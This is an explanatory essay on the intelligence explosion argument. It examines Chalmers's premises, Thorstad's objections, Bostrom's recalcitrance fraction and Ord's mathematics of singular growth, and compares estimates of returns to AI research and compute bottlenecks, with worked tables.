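Walsh and Chalmers both noted that exponential growth on one scale is linear on a logarithmic scale, so whether there is an explosion can depend on how we measure intelligence. This weakens one of Thorstad's objections. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that found exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead to about a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. To interpret the trend, we need to know which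 scale matches the ability to improve AI.

Chalmers tried to make the argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. His version needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. Programming might be such a capacity. If better programmers can write still better programmers, programming ability will explode, however we define intelligence. Other abilities will explode only if they increase along with programming ability. Chalmers found this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. This version is easier to defend, but its conclusion is narrower, because we need separate evidence for every ability we care about.

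### Whether a cleverer system is a better designer

Chalmers's third premise rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. When he replied to 26 commentaries two years later, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

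His example was Alan Turing. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing helped to design the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than him, but could not have designed what he did. It's also hard to call the gap in design ability small when the results were so different.

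Walsh similarly argued that a machine can be good at a task without being good at improving its ability to do it. For example, human researchers, not the speech-recognition systems themselves, improved the algorithms that trained those systems. People, too, find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better at learning.

Walsh was right about speech recognition, but a system that writes software is different because writing software is part of AI research. Ord lists early cases in which AI helped find better methods for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices (the main calculation in such networks), and wrote code for new AI systems. He calls these cases minor, but they show that an AI's ability at a task can improve AI design when the task is part of that work.

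Chollet disagreed with the usual argument because he thought most of what we call human intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, tools and institutions. He argued that a whole civilisation builds AI, and that no single mind could take over that work, however clever it was. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, draw a related distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. A person today can do far more than a person could 10,000 years ago, although their brains are much the same.

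In reply, Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that played Go against itself and in three days surpassed the knowledge human players had built up over many generations. He also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents coordinating online, as evidence that a large group can be weaker than one excellent mind. Finally, he imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but whose computers ran no faster. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of only fifty, which he still considered a great deal.

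These replies refute the general claim that no single system can outdo a civilisation at anything, but they are less convincing about AI research. AlphaGo Zero could easily play millions of games, and every game had a clear winner. Researchers have no equally easy way to find out whether an idea will lead to a better AI, and the example of the fast-thinking researchers works only if waiting for experiments would not slow them down too much.

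### Whether the gains shrink

Even if a more intelligent system is a better designer, no explosion will follow if each gain is sufficiently smaller than the one before. In the invented figures below, people score 100 and build a first AI that scores 110.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is nine-tenths of the last | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
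| 2 | 121 | 120 | 116 |
| 5 | 161 | 148 | 121 |
| 10 | 259 | 188 | 121 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 264 | 121 |

The proportionality thesis implies constant percentage gains. If each gain is 10 per cent, the fiftieth system scores more than a hundred times as high as people do. If the gains halve each time (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the score never exceeds 122, compared with 100 for people. If each gain is nine-tenths as large as the last, progress might look steady for several generations, but the score never reaches 270.

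Thorstad argues that gains normally shrink because researchers find the easy ideas first. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are the shrewdest and deepest-swimming. Replacing researchers with machines might speed up the search, but the remaining ideas would still be the harder ones. He adds that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, so even a large return on his ability would be little evidence of the returns after many rounds of improvement.

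Thorstad argues against a very strong claim, that machine intelligence will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He accepts that shrinking gains may not greatly hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A smaller explosion could still be alarming. In the middle column of the table, the process slows to a halt only after producing a system that scores more than two and a half times as high as people do, although nobody knows what such a score would mean in practice. Chalmers similarly argued that a limited rise in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if it came with a large rise in speed.

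#### Bostrom's fraction

Bostrom put the question as a fraction in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to gain one more point of intelligence. If a laboratory puts in 100 units of effort a year and each point of intelligence takes 20, the system gains 5 points a year.

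The rule is true by definition, like the rule that speed is distance divided by time. It is useful because it separates effort from the difficulty of the problem. Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, and its optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles every time intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel out and growth is linear. If recalcitrance halves every time intelligence doubles, growth is hyperbolic. In Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

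To make falling recalcitrance plausible, Bostrom supposed that a system's capacity had been doubling every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which he compared to Moore's law plus improvements in software. Thorstad disputes both the doubling and the constant effort. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Keeping Moore's law going also took about eighteen times as much research by 2014 as it had in 1971, so recalcitrance seems to have risen.

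Bostrom also suggested that an AI might improve quickly by absorbing a huge library, by running on more hardware or through a single missing insight. Thorstad accepts that data and hardware bring gains, but not that the gains must continue all the way to superintelligence. He regards the single insight as a hope without evidence. Language models have since been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This made them much more capable, but the gains came over several years and many models, with no sudden leap to superintelligence.

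#### Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky analyzed self-improvement as a form of investment. An AI uses its abilities to improve itself, and whether this leads to an explosion depends on how much ability it gains and whether the gains keep up as it reinvests them. Nobody had observed such a system, so he used indirect evidence, including the evolution of the human brain.

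Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should favour a larger brain only while the benefit outweighs the extra energy use. Because our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, Yudkowsky inferred that the benefit of additional brain tissue had been increasing, presumably because improvements in the brain's "software" made better use of it. If each improvement had helped much less than the one before, growth should have stopped earlier.

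The growth of brains during evolution is evidence against the idea that returns to intelligence always fall quickly. But brains might also have grown because better food made their energy needs easier to meet, or because people had to outwit one another, in which case a larger brain could be an advantage without being much better at anything else. Evolution also selected for survival and reproduction, and the returns to AI research may be quite different. Yudkowsky himself called the subject an open problem.

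Science is a closer comparison, but less encouraging for Yudkowsky. Chollet argued that science already improves its own tools and yet progresses at a roughly linear pace. In his reply, Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history but tended to blame human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hold back a single unified agent. If he is right, AIs doing research could escape this pattern, but not if the easy discoveries have run out, as Thorstad thinks. It is hard to tell which explanation is correct from the historical record alone, because all the scientists in it were human.

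### A hard case: superhuman only where answers are checkable

An AI could be superhuman at tasks where a computer can check the answer and ordinary at others. It would prove theorems and write fast, correct programs better than anyone alive, but it would choose research problems and judge whether surprising results matter only about as well as an average professional.

Under Chalmers's original definitions, it is unclear whether this system is an AI+, because there is no agreed way to weigh its mathematical ability against its judgement. His version without "intelligence" is easier to apply, because we can ask whether the system's programming ability would amplify itself and whether its judgement would improve along with it.

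Much of AI research produces results that a computer can check, such as whether a new program runs faster or a newly trained model makes fewer errors on a test. The AI could try thousands of variations on such problems and keep the best. But somebody must also decide which tests are worth passing, and whether a higher score reflects a real improvement or a trick that works only on the test. If that judgement stays at an ordinary level, it will slow the whole process. Suppose checkable work takes up nine-tenths of the research time and the AI does it instantly. The project would then go ten times faster, which would transform the field, but getting even better at checkable work would not speed it up further.

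Existing systems show some of this pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that when a language model criticises and revises its own answers, the improvement usually levels off after a few rounds. Without outside information about which answers are right, models often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own surrounding code, relies on external benchmarks and human-designed criteria. This doesn't show that self-improvement must stall, since a good benchmark might guide many rounds, and some researchers are now developing the evaluators alongside the agents.

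The AI might also get around its lack of good judgement by building a successor that has it, a possibility Chalmers noted for abilities in general. A superb programmer could write a learning system that acquires research judgement from experience. But the AI would still need to know whether this had worked. It could follow the successor's advice and see whether that leads to a better model, but this test requires a training run that may take weeks and many chips. The lack of judgement would then only delay the AI, and the length of the delay would depend on how often it has to run such tests.

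We therefore cannot determine from Good's argument what this AI would do. It might cause an explosion in mathematics and programming while progress elsewhere continued at close to its present pace. It might also cause a general explosion, if most of the judgement in AI research turns out to be easy to test.

### Which premises need measurement

Only part of the argument follows from definitions and logic. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities also surpasses them at designing machines. If every system creates a successor that is better by at least a fixed percentage, intelligence will eventually pass any given level. Bostrom's fraction is also true by definition.

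The remaining premises are empirical. Engineers will find out by trying whether human-level AI is possible and whether its makers can extend the method that produced it. Laws, supply chains and the motives of people and machines will determine whether there are defeaters. Testing the proportionality thesis requires comparing generations of AI to see how much a given improvement in one adds to the next when the numbers of chips and human researchers stay the same. Developers have usually added chips and researchers while also improving their AI, so a series of better AI systems is not enough to show that AI caused the improvement. Controlled experiments, or a model that separates the effects, are needed to estimate AI's contribution.

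## The mathematics of self-improvement

Good did not discuss how long each generation of machines would take. Economists and computer scientists have tried to estimate the timing with equations that link the speed of progress to the level a system has already reached. Small changes in the equations' assumptions can determine whether growth fades or reaches infinity within a few years.

### One equation and three kinds of growth

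Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. The most common equation is

dA/dt = kA^p

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises and k is a constant. The exponent p expresses how much past progress helps further progress.

If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is below 1, A still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, as in von Foerster's population curve, where p is close to 2.

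In the table, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of ln 3 (about 1.1) a year, which would triple it every year if the rate stayed constant.

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |
| 4.5 | 31 | 140 | 5.6 billion |
| 4.55 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

At p = 1.2, the first doubling takes about seven months, and each later doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. The time to infinity is 1 ÷ (k × (p − 1)), so it is very sensitive to p. It is about four and a half years at p = 1.2, nine years at 1.1 and 91 years at 1.01. After one year, the differences between the three columns are too small for most measurements of AI progress to detect.

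### Where the exponent comes from

Recent models of self-improving AI take p from an equation for research in general, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that measures their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them work on the same ideas or get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by about a quarter each time technology doubles. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to growth in the population, and with it the supply of researchers.

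Now suppose AI systems do all the research. The amount of research labour is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, this is the equation from the start of the section, with p = 1 + λ − β. Greater efficiency makes the next idea harder to find, but it also enlarges the workforce looking for it. Progress accelerates if the second effect is stronger, that is, if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, p is 1.2.

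Ord uses r for the exponent p, while Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's influential 2025 analysis uses it for λ ÷ β, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. From here on, r has the second meaning. Both r and p pass 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5 but p is only 1.1, so the model takes twice as long to reach infinity from the same initial growth rate.

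This model covers only the quantity of AI labour and leaves out its intelligence. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would if that helped more. But the argument works only if AI can already do every part of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that Jones's equation lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

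Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labour. Each kind of improvement has its own rate of return, and growth keeps accelerating indefinitely only if both rates exceed 1. In this model, an explosion can happen even though AI never takes over every task, provided the share left to humans shrinks fast enough. In simulations based on recent data, Tadepalli found an explosion in 49 per cent of cases.

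### Combining loops that are too weak alone

The exponent 1 + λ − β combines two feedback effects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for combining such effects using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total feedback is the sum of the loops' strengths.

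Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes AI systems 0.8 per cent more capable, and that a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up research by 0.75 per cent. This loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. Efficiency also affects research directly, because researchers build on earlier ideas but have fewer easy ones left. Jones's equation gives this effect a strength of 1 − β, which is 0.6 if β is 0.4. Together the two effects total 1.2. When the total is above 1, AI progress keeps speeding up even without growth in computing power or human staff, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. They estimate that today's loops are still too weak for it. They also point out that elasticities can change as AI improves, so acceleration may not last.

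Besides improving software, AI might design better chips and earn money to buy more of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that doubling AI labour eventually makes software 1.62 times as efficient, which corresponds to an r of 0.7. On its own, this loop would fade because 1.62 is less than the initial doubling. But suppose the same doubling of labour also leads to chips that are 1.15 times as good and enough extra income to buy 1.15 times as many. AI labour depends on all three, so it rises by a factor of 1.62 × 1.15 × 1.15, or about 2.14. Because this is more than a doubling, growth accelerates, even though each of the three loops would fade without the others.

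In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (April 2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model a whole economy with several fields of research, where progress in one field can make research in another more productive. Higher output also finances more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this result as long as automation advances fast enough.

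Davidson and colleagues thus show that a low r for software does not rule out an explosion. But the chip and income loops require factories, customers and investors, so a program could not cause this kind of explosion just by improving its own code. The six-year figure also depends on how quickly these loops can run, which Ord examines in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

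With the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. He considers the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), in which the speed of progress can depend on the current level, A, in any way. The time A takes to become infinite is the sum of the times that each small rise takes. If this total is finite, the model has a singularity, and Ord calls the growth singular.

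When p = 1.2, each doubling of A takes 13 per cent less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings take 4.55 years in total. If the speed of progress is instead A × log A, the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite.

This growth is still extremely fast. If A starts at 2 and follows dA/dt = A × ln A, with time in years, it is about 7 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four. Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, partly because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world. Ord suggests it might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slowly with the population, in proportion to log A. Total progress is then proportional to A × log A.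 He admits that the range of such rules is narrow and that a little duplicated effort, or slightly harder ideas, could easily push growth out of that range.

A rising growth rate alone therefore does not show that a singularity is coming. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in the first year but remain finite at every date.

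### Growth in steps

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, as if every tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next, but developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help them. Ord compares this feedback to the howl of a microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel round the loop, so the volume rises in steps. The steps are short enough for a smooth curve to describe them well, but many steps in AI research take months or years.

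Suppose that each generation of AI takes one year and increases A by the square of its current value. Starting from 2, A is 6 after one year, 42 after two, 1,806 after three and about 3.3 million after four. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity from the same starting point after six months. The stepwise version never reaches infinity, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any rule of improvement with finite gains, however large, if generations have a minimum length.

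Ord proves that a stepwise process reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite period and A eventually passes every level. He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradox about completing infinitely many steps. Generation times that shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of the generation, don't meet it, but times that shrink as 1/n^1.01 just do. The size of each improvement hardly matters, because A can pass every level through ever smaller additions if they don't shrink too quickly.

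A model without a singularity can be far more explosive than a model with one over any period people care about. Ord illustrates this with two extreme processes. In the first, the generation times shrink as 1/n and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, they shrink as 1/n^1.01 and each generation adds only 1/n to A. Only the second reaches infinity in finite time. But if the first generation takes a year in both and A starts at 1, the first process produces a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The second takes about a hundred years to become infinite, and after 99 years it has reached only a little over 400.

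The generation time is easy to confuse with the doubling time. If each generation takes a year but produces ten times as many doublings as the last, the doubling time falls towards zero but the generation time stays at a year, so there is no singularity. Ord suggests that regulators could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

The feedback loops in AI development run at very different speeds. An agent can rewrite the program around its model in seconds, but Ord expects that loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. Better ways to train a model take months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues includes research outside software and ends in a singularity, so its final stage is unrealistic if any essential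 loop has a minimum duration.

### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a self-accelerating process in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). As Ord retells it, AI systems take over the research that keeps computers doubling in speed, and they themselves run on the faster computers. This is the "speed explosion" that Chalmers described 25 years later, in which successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years.

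Moravec found that speed need not double with each generation for an infinite series of generations to finish in a finite time. Suppose the first generation takes two years. If later generations are 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on times as fast as the first, the whole series takes about 3.3 years, but if they are only 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on times as fast, the total time is infinite.

Each generation of chips takes time to design and make, however fast the designers think. The table gives computer speed relative to the start if each doubling must take at least a certain time.

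| Time elapsed | No minimum | 1-month minimum | 3-month minimum | 6-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 years | infinite | 64 | 32 | 16 |
| 5 years | – | 262,144 | 512 | 64 |
| 6 years | – | 1.1 billion | 8,192 | 256 |

With a three-month minimum, computers are 32 times as fast after four years and then become 16 times as fast every year. This is ordinary exponential growth, though very fast. The minimum greatly changes the outcome, but all four columns are the same for the first three and a half years, so someone with only those figures could not tell which column they were in.

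Ord similarly concludes that, for AI in general, no measurement over a limited range can settle whether growth is singular unless we assume a particular equation, because the answer depends on how growth behaves at arbitrarily high levels. An exponent above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against it. Knowing how the exponent is changing and how far the generation time can fall may be at least as useful.

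Solomonoff's example also ignores that each doubling under Moore's law requires more research than the last, so computers that run twice as fast would not halve the time to the next doubling.

### Infinities that depend on the measure

A quantity can also reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose we measure an AI system by the average number of tasks it completes between mistakes. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time makes one mistake in 100 tasks, and at 99.9 per cent it makes one in 1,000. If it reaches 100 per cent, this average becomes infinite, but the system has merely stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

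Physicists had a similar problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations contained an infinity at the edge of a black hole, and it took physicists decades to establish that his choice of coordinates caused it. The infinity at the centre remains in any coordinates.

Ord thinks a widely used measure of AI progress has the same weakness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates a system's "time horizon" as the length of task it can complete half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task that METR tests, but it might still be poor at learning from experience, or much less capable than a later system on harder problems.

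Algorithmic efficiency could be a similarly misleading measure, because it could go to infinity while AI remained worse than people at research whose quality nobody can check automatically.

The choice between an ordinary and a logarithmic scale can decide whether growth counts as super-exponential (faster than exponential). But if a quantity becomes infinite, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date, so we can ask whether a singularity lies ahead without deciding which scale is more natural.

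### Where growth would level off

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. He describes a plausible intelligence explosion in phases. At first, human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over more of their work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Finally, AI approaches some upper limit and progress levels off.

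The three-month column in the table above follows this course as far as the fast exponential phase. To add the upper limit, modellers often use the logistic equation, in which the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit has been reached. If the limit is 10,000 times the starting level, the growth rate has fallen by only 1 per cent of its initial value when AI is 100 times better than at the start, and by 10 per cent when it is 1,000 times better. The rate has halved when AI is halfway to the limit, but by then only one doubling remains. Early data would therefore contain almost no sign of where the limit was.

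In Jones's equation with p = 0.8, A rises forever, though its percentage growth rate keeps falling, so diminishing returns alone would not produce this plateau. A plateau requires an additional assumption, such as a best possible design, or a system so complex that further changes do as much harm as good.

Ord lists several possible limits on self-improvement. The starting system might have weaknesses that stop it from getting far. Training data might be missing for some skills, especially those that people find hard to put into words. Neural networks might be far less efficient than some other kind of algorithm, and silicon chips far less efficient than the laws of physics allow. Even with perfect algorithms and hardware, the supply of matter and energy would set a limit. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding to others would be slow.

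An explosion could stop at any of these levels, so two explosions could produce systems with different capabilities. Even one that stopped early could matter. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

The highest limit on self-improvement is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn facts that it could not deduce. It could not reliably predict a chaotic system such as the weather far in advance, and it could still lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage. Some writers assume that an intelligence explosion would continue until it reached this limit, and wrongly treat the resulting AI as all-knowing.

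## Diminishing returns and other limits on self-improvement

An AI that sets out to build a better successor needs most of what its human makers needed. It needs access to its own weights and training programs, text or practice tasks for training, and tests that show whether a change has helped. It also needs a lot of computing power to run copies of itself as researchers, carry out their experiments and train the successor. The equations for AI labour include only the computing power used to run the researchers. A shortage of any of the other resources could hold the AI back even if it never ran out of ideas.

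### Three feedback loops

The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the programs around a model, and the results run on existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips and equipment for making them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. The times below are rough figures for today's industry, where people still do much of the work.

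| Loop | One round of improvement | Rough time today |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Rewrite the program around a model, known as its scaffolding | Seconds to hours |
| Software | Fine-tune an existing model on new examples | Days to weeks |
| Software | Train a new leading model from scratch | Several months |
| Chip technology | Design a new chip and make it in an existing factory | Two to three years |
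| Chip technology | Develop a new lithography method, for printing circuits on silicon | Decades |
| Chip production | Build and equip a new chip factory | Three to five years |

The lithography used for today's finest chips took more than thirty years to go from first experiments in the 1980s to mass production in 2019.

AI could shorten all these times, but not equally. Eth and Davidson (2025) suggest in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could make the next model ten times as large and still cut a two-month training run to about three weeks, though each generation would then improve less. Faster thinking also shortens chip design, but a silicon wafer still spends months in the factory.

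Most estimates of the returns to research focus on the software loop because it is the fastest of the three and the only one that needs no factories.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

In most industries, steady progress has required more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, documented this and is the source of Thorstad's figure for the research behind Moore's law. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the result for industries from agriculture to semiconductors: if the number of researchers stays the same, a 1 per cent rise in the level of technology speeds up further progress by well under 1 per cent.

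That rules out an explosion with a fixed number of human researchers, but not one in which better technology also supplies more researchers. Even in computer chips, where ideas clearly got harder to find, research kept producing large gains. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, though they think the estimate may be too high.

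They explain the condition for an explosion with a toy model in which AI systems write research papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them, and progress slows down. If it takes three papers, they need six weeks, and progress speeds up. The dividing line is four papers, twice as many as the first doubling took, which corresponds to an r of 1.

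Eth and Davidson estimate r for real software by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For computer algorithms in general, efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28 per cent a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 per cent, so r is about 4. The other figures in the table are estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that Eth and Davidson cite.

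| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, used for planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson trust the estimate for image recognition most, and it puts r between 0.8 and 2.4. Improvements made after the main training, such as better scaffolding, might raise r by up to a factor of two, and so might new abilities that efficiency figures miss. With these adjustments, their best guess is 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when computing power was growing fast, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. For a world with fixed hardware, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

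The adjustments are judgements large enough to determine the answer. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also finds that estimates for several fields of AI fall on both sides of 1, and warns that the measures of research effort and progress are both very imperfect. For instance, counting researchers gives a new graduate the same weight as the inventor of a major technique.

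An r below 1 would still allow a burst of progress. If full automation of AI research cut the time for the first doubling of AI software to one month, then with r at 0.7 each doubling would take 35 per cent longer than the last, but the software would still become about 30 times better in ten months. With r at 3, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth less than five days, and the formula would reach infinity after about 81 days.

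### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, often small ones, and an idea that looks good on paper may fail in training. If a laboratory had a million automated researchers but a fixed supply of chips, nearly all of the researchers might be waiting to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. At zero, the inputs are perfect complements, like left and right shoes. Above 1, adding more of one input can raise output without limit even if the other is fixed. The table shows research output in an invented example where the number of AI researchers rises and experimental computing power stays the same. The two inputs start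 out equally important.

| AI researchers | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, research never gets even twice as fast, no matter how many AI researchers join. With any elasticity below 1, a software-only explosion is possible only if new ideas get easier to find as technology advances, and so quickly that human researchers alone would have produced an explosion.

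Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity is 2.58, which would make an intelligence explosion plausible.

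However, the leading models also grew enormously, so an experiment at close to full scale needed far more computing power in 2024 than in 2014. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second model, in which the input is the number of such experiments a company can afford instead of raw computing power. Experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, yet companies spent a rising share of their money on them, as would be expected if they could not do without them. The second model gives an estimated elasticity of substitution of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

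The data cannot show which model is right. There are 27 observations, one per company per year, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the ratio of research to training computing, which the second model treats as the number of full-scale experiments, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated computing prices differently. In any case, no company in the sample increased its research staff a thousandfold while its stock of chips stayed the same.

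Eth and Davidson answer this objection by arguing that better algorithms also let experiments use less compute. If researchers could train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop, each could run experiments that once took a data centre. This helps with experiments of a fixed size, but Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make experiments and full-scale training more efficient in the same proportion. If every new leading model uses up the gain in efficiency, the laboratory can run no more full-scale experiments than before.

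Small experiments offer a better way to avoid the computing bottleneck. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems doing research might also choose experiments more carefully, catch errors before a run starts and stop failed runs early. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, extrapolating from small experiments doesn't prevent the bottleneck unless AI keeps getting better at it.

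### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some algorithms also help much more when there are many chips to run them on. According to a widely used estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models, removed one innovation at a time and measured how much more computing power the models then needed to predict text as accurately. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations from the literature contributed less than another factor of ten, so most of the 22,000-fold gain remained unexplained.

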